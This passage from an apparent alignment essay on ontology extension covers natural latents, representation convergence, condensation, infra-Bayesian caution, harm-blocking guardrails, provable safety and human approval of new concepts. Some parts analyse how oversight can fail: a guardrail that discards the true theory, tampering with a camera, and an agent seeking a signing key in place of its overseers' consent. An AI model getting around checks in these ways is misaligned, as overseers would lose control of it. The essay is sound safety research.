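Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Suppose Alice has a mediator and wants it to be a function of any latent Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, which is a mediator because once he knows $X_1$, learning $X_2$ gives him no more information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. These two requirements define redundancy. The argument must assume that Alice's latent is a mediator, because a constant is also a function of anything Bob might use but contains no information about $X_1$ or $X_2$.

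### Two batches of coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is in effect the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. They are likely to differ only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 on either side, so the median is in doubt for about 6% of possible biases, and there it is uncertain by up to one bit. This suggests an average error of roughly 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058, and the theorem then says that the bias determines the median to within

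$$0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

The bound is loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

The example shows translation in one direction only, since the median gives little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent, but two batches never give exactly the same estimate. Even if Carol rounds her estimates to the nearest tenth, knowing one batch still leaves nearly half a bit of uncertainty about the rounded estimate from the other. Coarser rounding makes the batches agree more often but discards information they share, so the rounded value is a worse mediator.

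### Where the guarantee stops

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose a lobby and a canteen are each crowded on half of all days, and they match on three days out of four. Every combination sometimes occurs, so a variable that you could always read off either place would have to be constant. A constant does not mediate between the two places, because they are correlated. The concept of "busy days" may still be useful to the delivery robot, but the theorem does not guarantee that another model contains an equivalent. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some variable can be determined with certainty from either observation alone, and the observations are independent given that variable.

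The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on what the observations are, because a latent can be redundant across one set of observations but not another. For example, temperature is redundant across two large regions of a gas, since it can be estimated from either region alone, but not across two single molecules, since one molecule's speed is weak evidence of the temperature.

They also have to agree on how probable the observations are, and near agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample using a communication channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input. Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. For Alice, the message is a natural latent containing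 a million bits. For Bob, the input and output are almost independent, so an empty latent is natural. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

A single garbled message would convert Alice to Bob's view, so this resembles a small change of theory. It seems right that her concepts should change when her view of the channel does, but this means a concept can be natural in a model and disappear after one surprising observation. Wentworth and Lorell partly fix this by constructing the latents differently. In the example, the agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound on the disagreement is weak and gets worse as the number of variables grows.

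The need for agreement is a serious limitation for ontology extension, because people often replace a theory when its predictions fail. For science, Wentworth and Lorell claim only that an old theory's natural latents over two parts of the world will carry over if the old theory predicted those parts correctly and the new theory's latents explain all the interactions between them. This could cover Newtonian mass at everyday speeds. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the agents may disagree about everything else. The robot's old and new models make the same predictions about ordinary rooms, so "room" may well translate there. But they make different predictions about what happens when the lift doors open, and the theorem does not establish whether a lift car is a room.

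Redundancy also excludes anything the observations do not reveal, such as the difference between the real diamond and its perfect copy. The prospects are slightly better for detecting hidden tampering. A latent over two pictures from the same camera would not reveal a photograph taped over the lens, but if one observation is a picture and the other is the weight on the shelf, the photograph would make them inconsistent. The designers would have to choose observations that are hard to fake together.

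The theorem does not give a way to find a translation, even when one is certain to exist. For example, Bob might use an encrypted copy of $X_1$ as his latent. Alice's latent is still a function of his, but she may never be able to compute that function. De Blanc's map between models came with a search procedure, although the best match it found could be wrong.

The theorem is more helpful to someone who already has a candidate latent. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a neural network. Suppose a researcher finds some directions in the network's activations that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. The activations along those directions must approximately encode the die's bias, and may encode more. If instead the researcher can estimate these activations from either batch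 of numbers, the bias must approximately encode them, though they may capture only part of it, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. If both conditions hold, the activations and the bias approximately encode each other. This would also be useful for specifying goals, because people care about things like friends and trees, which are latent variables in their own models of the world.

### Whether different minds use the same concepts

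The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader claim that the world contains many such latents and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. The theorem gives some reason to expect this. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so it is useful to a system with limited capacity that predicts one part of the world from another. It also contains all the information that can be recovered from each part alone, which is useful to a system that may lose some of its inputs. Wentworth and Lorell add that babies must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to, because they learn new words from a handful of examples.

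The best-known evidence from AI systems comes from work on the platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as neural networks grow and improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. To test this, researchers give a vision model pictures and a language model the matching captions. Each model turns each item into a list of numbers, and the researchers compare how the two models arrange the items.

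*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two flaws in the usual comparisons. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of all the items. Its score for unrelated models rises with the length of the lists, so larger models look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because they allow more comparisons.

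Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched captions, and measuring the best score that still resulted. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between the linear CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

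A local measure held up much better. For each item, it counts how many of the ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among the ten nearest in the other. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is only about 1%. The measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction, and tests with video showed a similar trend for the larger video models. More capable models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

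The result for overall arrangement may not be final. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Other studies suggest that some of the similarity has little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA score of 0.612. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared design and concludes that training makes them less similar.

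*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examined four models. Three reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that don't look alike. If the models had converged on meaning, synonyms should have been easier to group. The pattern fits better with models learning which words tend to appear together in the text they all trained on.

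This supports the more general objection that AI systems converge because they all learn from human data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they mostly record things of roughly human size. A vision model and a language model may represent cars similarly because people photograph cars and write about them, so the similarity is weak evidence about how a system trained only on particle collisions or the motion of galaxies would represent the world. A defender can reply that training on everything at once should still lead to one shared model, although the combined data would still come from instruments that people designed, and concepts that work at one scale may not combine neatly with those that work at another.

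I think the objection weakens the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis without refuting it. The gas would have a temperature even if nobody had written about it, and any observer who compared large regions of gas would find temperature useful. Convergence through human data could also be enough for some safety purposes, as long as developers keep training systems on human data. It would be least reliable for an AI that extends its ontology through its own experiments, because its data would no longer come from people.

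Even a strong similarity between two models' representations would not guarantee that a goal translates from one to the other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that models with similar internal structures need not represent the same thing. Finding that two networks place the same pictures near each other also doesn't identify a variable that mediates and is redundant. Most of these tests use fixed pictures and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that extending them to models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored.

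### Condensation, a rival account

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, also aims to show when different agents will use the same concepts, but it covers whole systems of concepts instead of one latent at a time. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The goal is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little as possible.

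Suppose questions about fluids need ten pages of notes, questions about animal populations also need ten, and four of those pages, on differential equations, are the same for both. If each subject has its own complete notebook, the clerk handles 20 pages for a visitor who asks about both. If everything is in one notebook, the clerk handles 16 pages for every visitor, even one who asks about only one subject. The best arrangement puts the four shared pages in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. The clerk then handles ten pages for a visitor with one question and 16 for a visitor with both, which is at least as good as the other arrangements for every visitor. The shared notebook represents a concept.

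In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and their lengths are entropies. A model is a perfect condensation if, for every set of questions, the latents needed to answer them contain no more information than the answers. Eisenstat proved that if two models are perfect condensations of the same variables, their concepts correspond. More precisely, each latent, together with the more general latents above it, is a function of its counterpart in the other model and the latents above that counterpart. An approximate version of this result covers models that are nearly perfect condensations.

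*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives an example with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. A model with latents for each cluster's centre, each group's centre and the clusters' common shape scores fairly well, because a single point gives a quite accurate estimate of its cluster's centre. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most sets of points, however good its predictions are.

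They also show that any natural latent gives a simple condensation, so the agreement between two agents who both use natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation can guarantee more, since it also covers hierarchies such as clusters within groups, but it requires more of Bob. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to any mediator he chooses, including a raw copy of $X_1$. In condensation that choice would score badly, because he would have to fetch all of $X_1$ to answer a question about $X_2$ alone. The theorem for perfect condensations would then not apply.

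Condensation also has gaps. Demski points out that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) discusses a random walk, which can be summarised by recording its position at a few chosen times and then filling in the stretches between them. If two people choose different times, each latent in one summary depends on a small number of latents in the other, rather than matching exactly one. A goal defined on one latent might still translate, but it would become a condition on several.

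Like natural latents, condensation assumes that the agents already agree on some variables, as Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and relevance*. But it allows new latents that can't be defined in terms of the old concepts, so a model can gain a new idea and still count as well organised. Demski suggests building machine-learning systems that resemble condensations to make them easier to interpret. That might also make their concepts easier to carry from one version to the next, provided the versions still agree about the observations those concepts depend on.

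## Choosing actions while the ontology may be incomplete

Even if the delivery robot's concepts will one day translate into a better ontology, it has to deliver parcels now with an ontology that may lack something important. It needs a way to act acceptably before anyone fills the gap.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor proposed infra-Bayesianism, an alternative that allows partial hypotheses, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In the simplest case, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The hypothesis is true if the actual probabilities always lie in the set.

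Suppose the robot reads its wheel counter after each ride in the small room and then sees a corridor. A partial hypothesis can predict that the counter will not have moved, while leaving the probability of each corridor unspecified. Its credal set contains every distribution in which the counter stays still, including one in which corridor B is certain and one in which corridor B is impossible. This hypothesis can be true of a building with a lift, even though the robot has no concept of a lift and all its complete maps are false.

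A set of distributions does not give the robot a single expected reward. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore finds the lowest expected reward in the set for each action, and picks the action for which that figure is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{\mu \in K_a} \mathbf{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)],$$

where $K_a$ is the credal set for action $a$, and $r(a,o)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ and observing $o$.

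Say the robot has a parcel for corridor B. Going through the small room takes 20 seconds if it opens on B and 120 seconds if it opens on A, because the robot then has to go round. A ramp always takes 60 seconds. If $q$ is the chance that the room opens on B, going through it takes $120 - 100q$ seconds on average. A robot that maximises ordinary expected utility needs a single value for $q$. With 0.7, it expects the small room to take 50 seconds and goes through it. A robot that believes only that $q$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9 considers the worst case, 90 seconds, and takes the ramp. Compared with the small room, the ramp saves an average of 30 seconds a trip if $q$ is 0.3 and wastes 30 if $q$ is 0.9.

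People often choose this way too. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as one on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less for the second urn. No single probability of drawing red explains this, because the expected values of the two bets on an urn must add up to $100. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case rule values each bet on that urn at $40.

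The rule can protect an agent from someone who understands it better than it understands them. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) imagines two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain five cents. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's, so it asks a question he will get wrong unless he would get both right. Bob loses 47.5 cents per round on average. An agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose declines to bet, because any bet could have a negative expected value. It doesn't need a model of Omega, which would be at least as complicated as the agent itself.

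### Updating without abandoning a plan

Learning from observations is harder with credal sets than with single distributions. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If someone draws a yellow ball, you win a prize. Otherwise, you learn only that the ball isn't yellow, and you win if you correctly guess whether it is red or black. Before the draw, planning to guess black gives you exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, since 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. Planning to guess red guarantees only a one-third chance.

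Now you hear that the ball isn't yellow. If you apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, black guarantees nothing, because the urn may contain no black balls. Red still guarantees one third, so you abandon your plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by adding a constant to each distribution, equal to the value it gave to outcomes the observation ruled out. A distribution with no black balls had 60 yellow ones, so its constant is two thirds. With these constants included, black is still worth two thirds in every case and red as little as one third, so you keep to the plan.

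### What the agent learns, and what its caution costs

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove that an agent can learn with a list of partial hypotheses. For a hypothesis $M$ in the list, let $v(M)$ be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew $M$ was true. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is how far its expected total reward falls short of $T\,v(M)$. In the settings the paper studies in detail, regret grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ when $M$ is true, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The environment may change its behaviour in response to the agent, as long as it stays within the limits $M$ sets.

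Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent eventually does about as well as the most favourable of these guarantees. Suppose the robot's list also includes the hypothesis that the small room opens on B with a chance of at least 0.65 on every trip, even if that chance varies. This guarantees an average of at most 55 seconds through the small room. If the hypothesis is true, the robot will eventually average 55 seconds or less, even though it preferred the ramp at first.

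This requires much less than realizability, but the list must still include a true hypothesis. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing. Depending on the environment, hypotheses narrow enough to be useful may need nearly as much detail as complete ones. For example, "The wheel counter will not move" is easy to state and useful, but a comparable rule about how people behave in a crowded lobby may need a long list of exceptions.

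Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and learning can be slow. For an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the regret bound after $T$ episodes is roughly $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. With 100 states, $S^{3/2}$ contributes a factor of 1,000. The available actions and guaranteed rewards are also the same in every round, which does not fit a robot that could permanently disable itself.

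Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured how much reward it lost by being cautious. The agent repeatedly chose between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worst case, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky.

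When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent knew this, it performed the same as the infra-Bayesian agent, with a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were risky had a median regret of 609.6 and a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. The misinformed agent had little chance to correct its belief in time, because the clearest evidence of a trap was the catastrophe itself. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent almost always chose the worse arm, and its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

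The comparison favours worst-case reasoning if designers can list the possible disasters but can't say how likely they are. They still have to choose which disasters to list, since an agent that prepared for every conceivable one would do nothing. The test used only tiny problems with a known set of outcomes, and the agent's hypotheses included the risky worlds from the start.

### Missing causes and missing outcomes

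An infra-Bayesian agent can handle some variables that are missing from its ontology. The robot doesn't need a variable for the lift's position if its hypotheses leave open which corridor will appear, because its credal set then allows for any effect the lift's position has on the corridors.

Worst-case reasoning cannot account for an outcome missing from the list of possible outcomes. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The doctor's hypotheses describe how symptom A depends on the doses and how symptom C depends on the doses and the other symptoms, but they don't specify how likely symptom B is. The method can handle this because B is on the list of outcomes and the reward function states how bad it is. A side effect that nobody had thought of would be missing from both the list and the reward function. Appel and Kosoy likewise fix the possible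 observations and the reward function in advance. If the robot's reward depends only on delivery times, worst-case reasoning about delivery times will not make it avoid knocking someone over.

If designers used raw camera images as the observations, anything visible would be included, but the reward function would have to identify an injured person from the pixels. This is again the problem of specifying a goal in terms of an agent's inputs.

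### Blocking actions that a plausible theory predicts will do harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, keeps ordinary, complete theories and applies caution to actions instead. A guardrail checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Averaging the estimate over all theories can be unsafe, because the true theory may be in the minority. The paper therefore uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible.

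To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior, and $I_t^{\alpha}$ the set of theories kept at time $t$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

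$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*, x, D_t) \le \max_{\tau \in I_t^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, x, D_t)$$

for every situation and action $x$ at every time $t$, where $D_t$ is the data so far. The proof rests on the fact that the true theory rarely does badly on its own data. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. Otherwise it stays in the set, and the maximum is at least as high as its own estimate.

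Caution can have serious drawbacks here too. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and the designers accept a 5% chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for theories that are almost certainly false.

The bound also requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior, so it doesn't apply to the robot described earlier, whose two hypotheses are both false. One is right about a light but greatly underestimates the chance of a person in the doorway, while the other is right about people but wrong about the light. If the designers wrongly assume that one of the two is true, give each a prior of one half and accept a 5% chance of failure, they can set $\alpha$ at 0.02. At first the guardrail keeps both hypotheses and makes the robot slow down. But the hypothesis that is right about people predicts the light badly, and after about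 600 trips its expected log-odds correspond to a probability below 0.02. The guardrail then drops that hypothesis and lets the robot drive through the doorway at full speed.

Adding a catch-all hypothesis that every named theory is false doesn't help much, because that hypothesis makes no prediction about harm. If the guardrail treats harm as certain under the catch-all, it blocks every action for as long as it keeps the catch-all.

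In the paper's experiment, the true reward pattern was always one of 1,024 possibilities, so it did not test a missing theory. An agent chose among ten arms, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was near zero, and explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was near one. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

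The guardrail is more promising against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so the guardrail can keep both. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This could help a robot with a photograph taped over its camera, provided at least one of its theories distinguishes the parcel from the photograph.

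In 2025, Bengio and colleagues developed the approach into a proposal for a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on a separate agent. The main addition for an incomplete ontology is that the list of theories can grow. The guarantee would still not hold until the system had generated the right theory, and separating the predictor from the agent does not make that happen sooner.

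### What a proof covers

Another approach is to prove that a system is safe before using it. David Dalrymple and colleagues described the general scheme in 2024. It needs a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system's actions could lead to them. The result is a proof that, if the world behaves as the model allows, the probability of an unacceptable outcome is no higher than a stated limit.

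Suppose engineers prove that the robot never drives through a closed door. One day the lift doors open while the lift car is on another floor, and the robot drives into the shaft. The proof is still correct, because the doors were open. But the model had no variable for whether there was a floor behind the door, and the specification did not forbid falling.

The example suggests a test for whether a proof survives an extension of the ontology. Suppose a map $\phi$ translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one. A proof that the robot can never reach a bad state carries over if two conditions hold:

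- Whenever the new model allows a move from $s$ to $s'$, the old model allowed a move from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(s')$.
- Every state that people consider bad in the new ontology translates into one that the old specification already forbade.

Finer detail about a door can pass this test. The lift fails it, because the old model did not allow a room to change its neighbours and had no forbidden state for the bottom of a shaft. Engineers can widen the old model to allow more moves, much as a credal set allows more probabilities. This protects against unexpected behaviour in the variables they listed. The robot can also check whether the model allowed each move it observes, and stop if it did not. That would work if the first unexpected move were a harmless ride in the lift, but not if it were a fall down the shaft.

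*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to make such proofs practical. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in both physical settings and software. It has since cancelled a planned round of grants for physical applications, and in May 2026 it refocused the programme on an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA says it made the change because frontier AI had progressed faster than it projected. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

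The new focus also suits proofs. People designed programming languages and processors, so a model of a program can be much more complete than a model of a building. But the model can still be missing variables. A proof that a program never outputs a secret key does not cover an attacker who works out the key from how long the program takes to run, unless the model includes time.

### Asking people

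The robot could ask its programmers whether a parcel in the lift car counts as delivered. But "programmer" is also a term in its ontology. Suppose the old model represents a programmer as whatever types instructions at a certain terminal. A richer model may distinguish the person at the keyboard, the account she uses, a script that sends messages from that account and an intruder who has stolen her password. To ask the programmers which of these is a programmer, the robot would first have to decide whom to ask. It would therefore have to rebind "programmer" before it could rely on programmers to settle other doubtful cases of utility rebinding.

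Designers can stop this regress by specifying a channel instead of a concept, for example by telling the robot to obey any message signed with a particular cryptographic key. The key means the same thing in both ontologies, but it is only a proxy for the people who hold it. An agent that wants permission may find it easier to get the key than to persuade them.

It seems better to settle who the programmers are before the robot relies on its new model. While the old and new models still identify the same people as typing, the programmers can confirm which part of the new model refers to them. The robot can then refuse to act on an instruction if it came from the programmers under one possible meaning of "the programmers" but not another, such as a message sent from the right account when nobody is in the office. This depends on the robot noticing that there are several possible meanings, so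 it reduces the problem without removing it.

### Generalising from a finite set of answers

People cannot answer every question, so designers would like to automate the answering, using a limited set of human answers. There is an argument that no such method can be both safe and useful.

Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, in some easy cases. An automated method uses their answers to produce a reporter, like those in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that answers the same question in other cases. The reporter must never answer yes when the true answer is no. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set, or it adds nothing.

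Any new yes must then be correct, so the designers can add it to the easy set, train another predictor and repeat. If they can always find a predictor with the information they need, the process stops only when it covers every case. A finite set of answers about familiar situations would then determine the right answer in situations nobody had imagined.

This is suspicious because extending a concept often depends on what people value. Imagine a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to its molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can no longer digest food from Earth, and it starves. Someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules might see the immediate result and call the dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond, however, is still a perfectly good diamond. A reporter that treats the two cases differently seems to have learned why people care about dogs and diamonds,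 even though its training data contained only plain factual answers. Refusing to answer unfamiliar questions requires similar information, because the reporter has to distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't.

The argument does not prove that the method is impossible. It derives no contradiction and doesn't show that the repeated process would reach every case. Critics have also pointed out that the question need not have an answer in every case. A reporter could call a case ambiguous, and a planner could still look for plans where the diamond is clearly safe. The process might also stop at a limited set of cases, such as those that follow logically from the original answers. Another objection is that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers but later applies its assumptions to cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. Assumptions that cover those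 cases too are much stronger, so there was less reason to accept them in the first place.

I find these replies convincing against the claim that such a method is impossible. People want it largely for cases where the answer is clear but a person could not check it, such as whether someone has swapped the diamond for a copy. The mirror-image dog is still a practical warning, because the question "is the dog healthy?" does not look ambiguous to the person asking it. Requiring that a yes is never wrong is also a much stricter standard than machine learning normally meets. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong answer, the chance of completing 50 rounds without one would be about 61%.

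### Approving new concepts

People could instead approve each extension before the system uses it. Some companies already control AI agents in a related way. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a commercial platform that has an ontology of job roles, business terms and workflows, and requires human authorisation for sensitive operations. The paper only proposes an ontology that evolves from the agents' own experience, as the highest level on its scale of future development.

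Approving an operation is easier than approving a concept. A reviewer can read the definition "a room whose neighbours change" and agree that it describes the lift, without noticing that parcels left inside may now count as delivered. Showing the reviewer situations in which the old and new models lead to different actions would help. Designers could also let the robot use a new concept for prediction before letting the concept affect the robot's goals or safety limits. The robot would learn when the lift opens on B, but would still have to deliver parcels to an ordinary room. This only partly separates prediction from action, because better predictions also change what the robot does.

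Reviewing becomes harder if the system never stops producing new ideas. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let $M_t$ be the observer's understanding at time $t$, $A_{t'}$ something the system produces at a later time $t'$, and $L$ the observer's error in predicting it. Novelty means that for every such $t'$ there is a still later time $t^*$ with

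$$\mathbf{E}[L(M_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbf{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})].$$

An observer who stops learning will always meet something later that is harder to predict. Learnability means that an observer who keeps watching predicts later products better than one who stopped earlier. Human approval therefore requires a reviewer who keeps up with the system, and a safety test from last year may not cover what the system does now. Sheth and colleagues add that the system's goals can change along with its products, and that parts that are safe separately may do harm together.

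Their conclusion about unpredictability follows almost directly from the definition. It concerns what the system will produce, not how much damage the output can do. A program that invents unpredictable chess openings is harmless if it can only move chess pieces. The definition also does not fit every system that extends its ontology. The delivery robot, for example, might need three new concepts in its first month and none for a year afterwards.

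Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot have safety, speed and novelty together, so its designers must limit one. They do not prove this, but it is a reasonable description of the tradeoff in requiring human approval. The robot can give up speed with little harm by leaving the lift alone until someone has reviewed its proposal. But a system that defends a computer network may meet a new kind of attack and have to act on a new concept before anyone has reviewed it.

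## Scientific revolutions as test cases

Scientists have replaced their ontologies many times, so we can compare the proposals for belief, translation and goals with real changes. Four useful cases are the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen, the redefinition of the chemical elements, the abandonment of the light ether and the splitting of Newtonian mass. For each, we can ask whether the old theory's failures were visible, whether the new concept could be stated in its vocabulary, what happened to the old terms, and whether a goal stated in those terms would have kept its purpose.

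### Phlogiston and oxygen

In the early eighteenth century, the chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that everything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it when burned. In this theory, a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a powder called calx. Heating the metal in air drove out the phlogiston and left the calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which was thought to be rich in phlogiston, restored the metal. A candle in a closed jar was thought to go out because the air could hold no more phlogiston.

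According to phlogiston theory, a metal loses phlogiston when it turns into calx, but 100 grams of mercury produces 108 grams of calx. Chemists had long known of such gains and had suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, or that particles of fire entered the metal through the walls of the flask. In 1774 Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed flask and found that the flask and its contents weighed the same afterwards, which was evidence against particles entering from outside. When he opened the flask, air rushed in, as it would if the tin had taken up part of the air inside.

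The old vocabulary could partly describe the new gas. Joseph Priestley obtained it by heating the calx of mercury, and found that a candle burned brighter and a mouse lived longer in it than in ordinary air. He called it dephlogisticated air, meaning air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore absorb more phlogiston. Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen, but he and Priestley disagreed about which substances were simple. Priestley thought a metal was a compound containing calx, while Lavoisier thought the metal was an element and the calx was a compound of metal and oxygen.

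The philosopher Thomas Kuhn called such pairs of theories incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* sets out the later version of his argument, which concerns the kinds of thing that a theory's laws are about. People learn the terms for these kinds together, and within one theory two kinds may overlap only if one includes the other. After a scientific revolution, scientists sort the same objects into kinds that only partly overlap the old ones. In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun is a planet and the earth is not, while in Copernicus's it is the other way round. Adding Copernicus's "planet" to Ptolemy's vocabulary would put the same object under two conflicting sets of laws. Kuhn concluded that nobody can translate between such theories, although a person can compare them by learning both languages.

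If Kuhn is right, an agent could keep its old and new models side by side but could not rely on a map like de Blanc's between them. The main reply is that two theories can be about the same things even if their words differ in meaning. Raatikainen describes the proposal that theories can be compared whenever their terms refer to the same things, and lists many philosophers who reject the theory of reference behind it. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed that theory, which holds that a scientific term can refer to whatever causes certain observable effects.

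Phlogiston is a hard case for this reply. If "phlogiston" means whatever causes burning, then it arguably referred to oxygen all along, which seems too generous. Nola (1980) argues that theoretical beliefs must help fix what a term refers to, since otherwise scientists could never discover that a term refers to nothing. If one of those beliefs is that phlogiston leaves the burning body, then "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, seeks a middle way by including the experimental conditions in the description, so that the description can stay exactly true when the theory changes. Programmers who tell an agent to value "whatever causes these pictures" face the same choice. A loose description will nearly always refer to something, though possibly the wrong thing, while a detailed one may refer to nothing.

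Some uses of the old terms did refer to something real. When Priestley reported how long a mouse lived in dephlogisticated air, he was stating a fact about oxygen, even though nothing fitted his definition of the term. In *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, Ladyman (2011) argues that some of phlogiston theory's central terms can be regarded as referring and that the theory partly described the causal structure of the world correctly.

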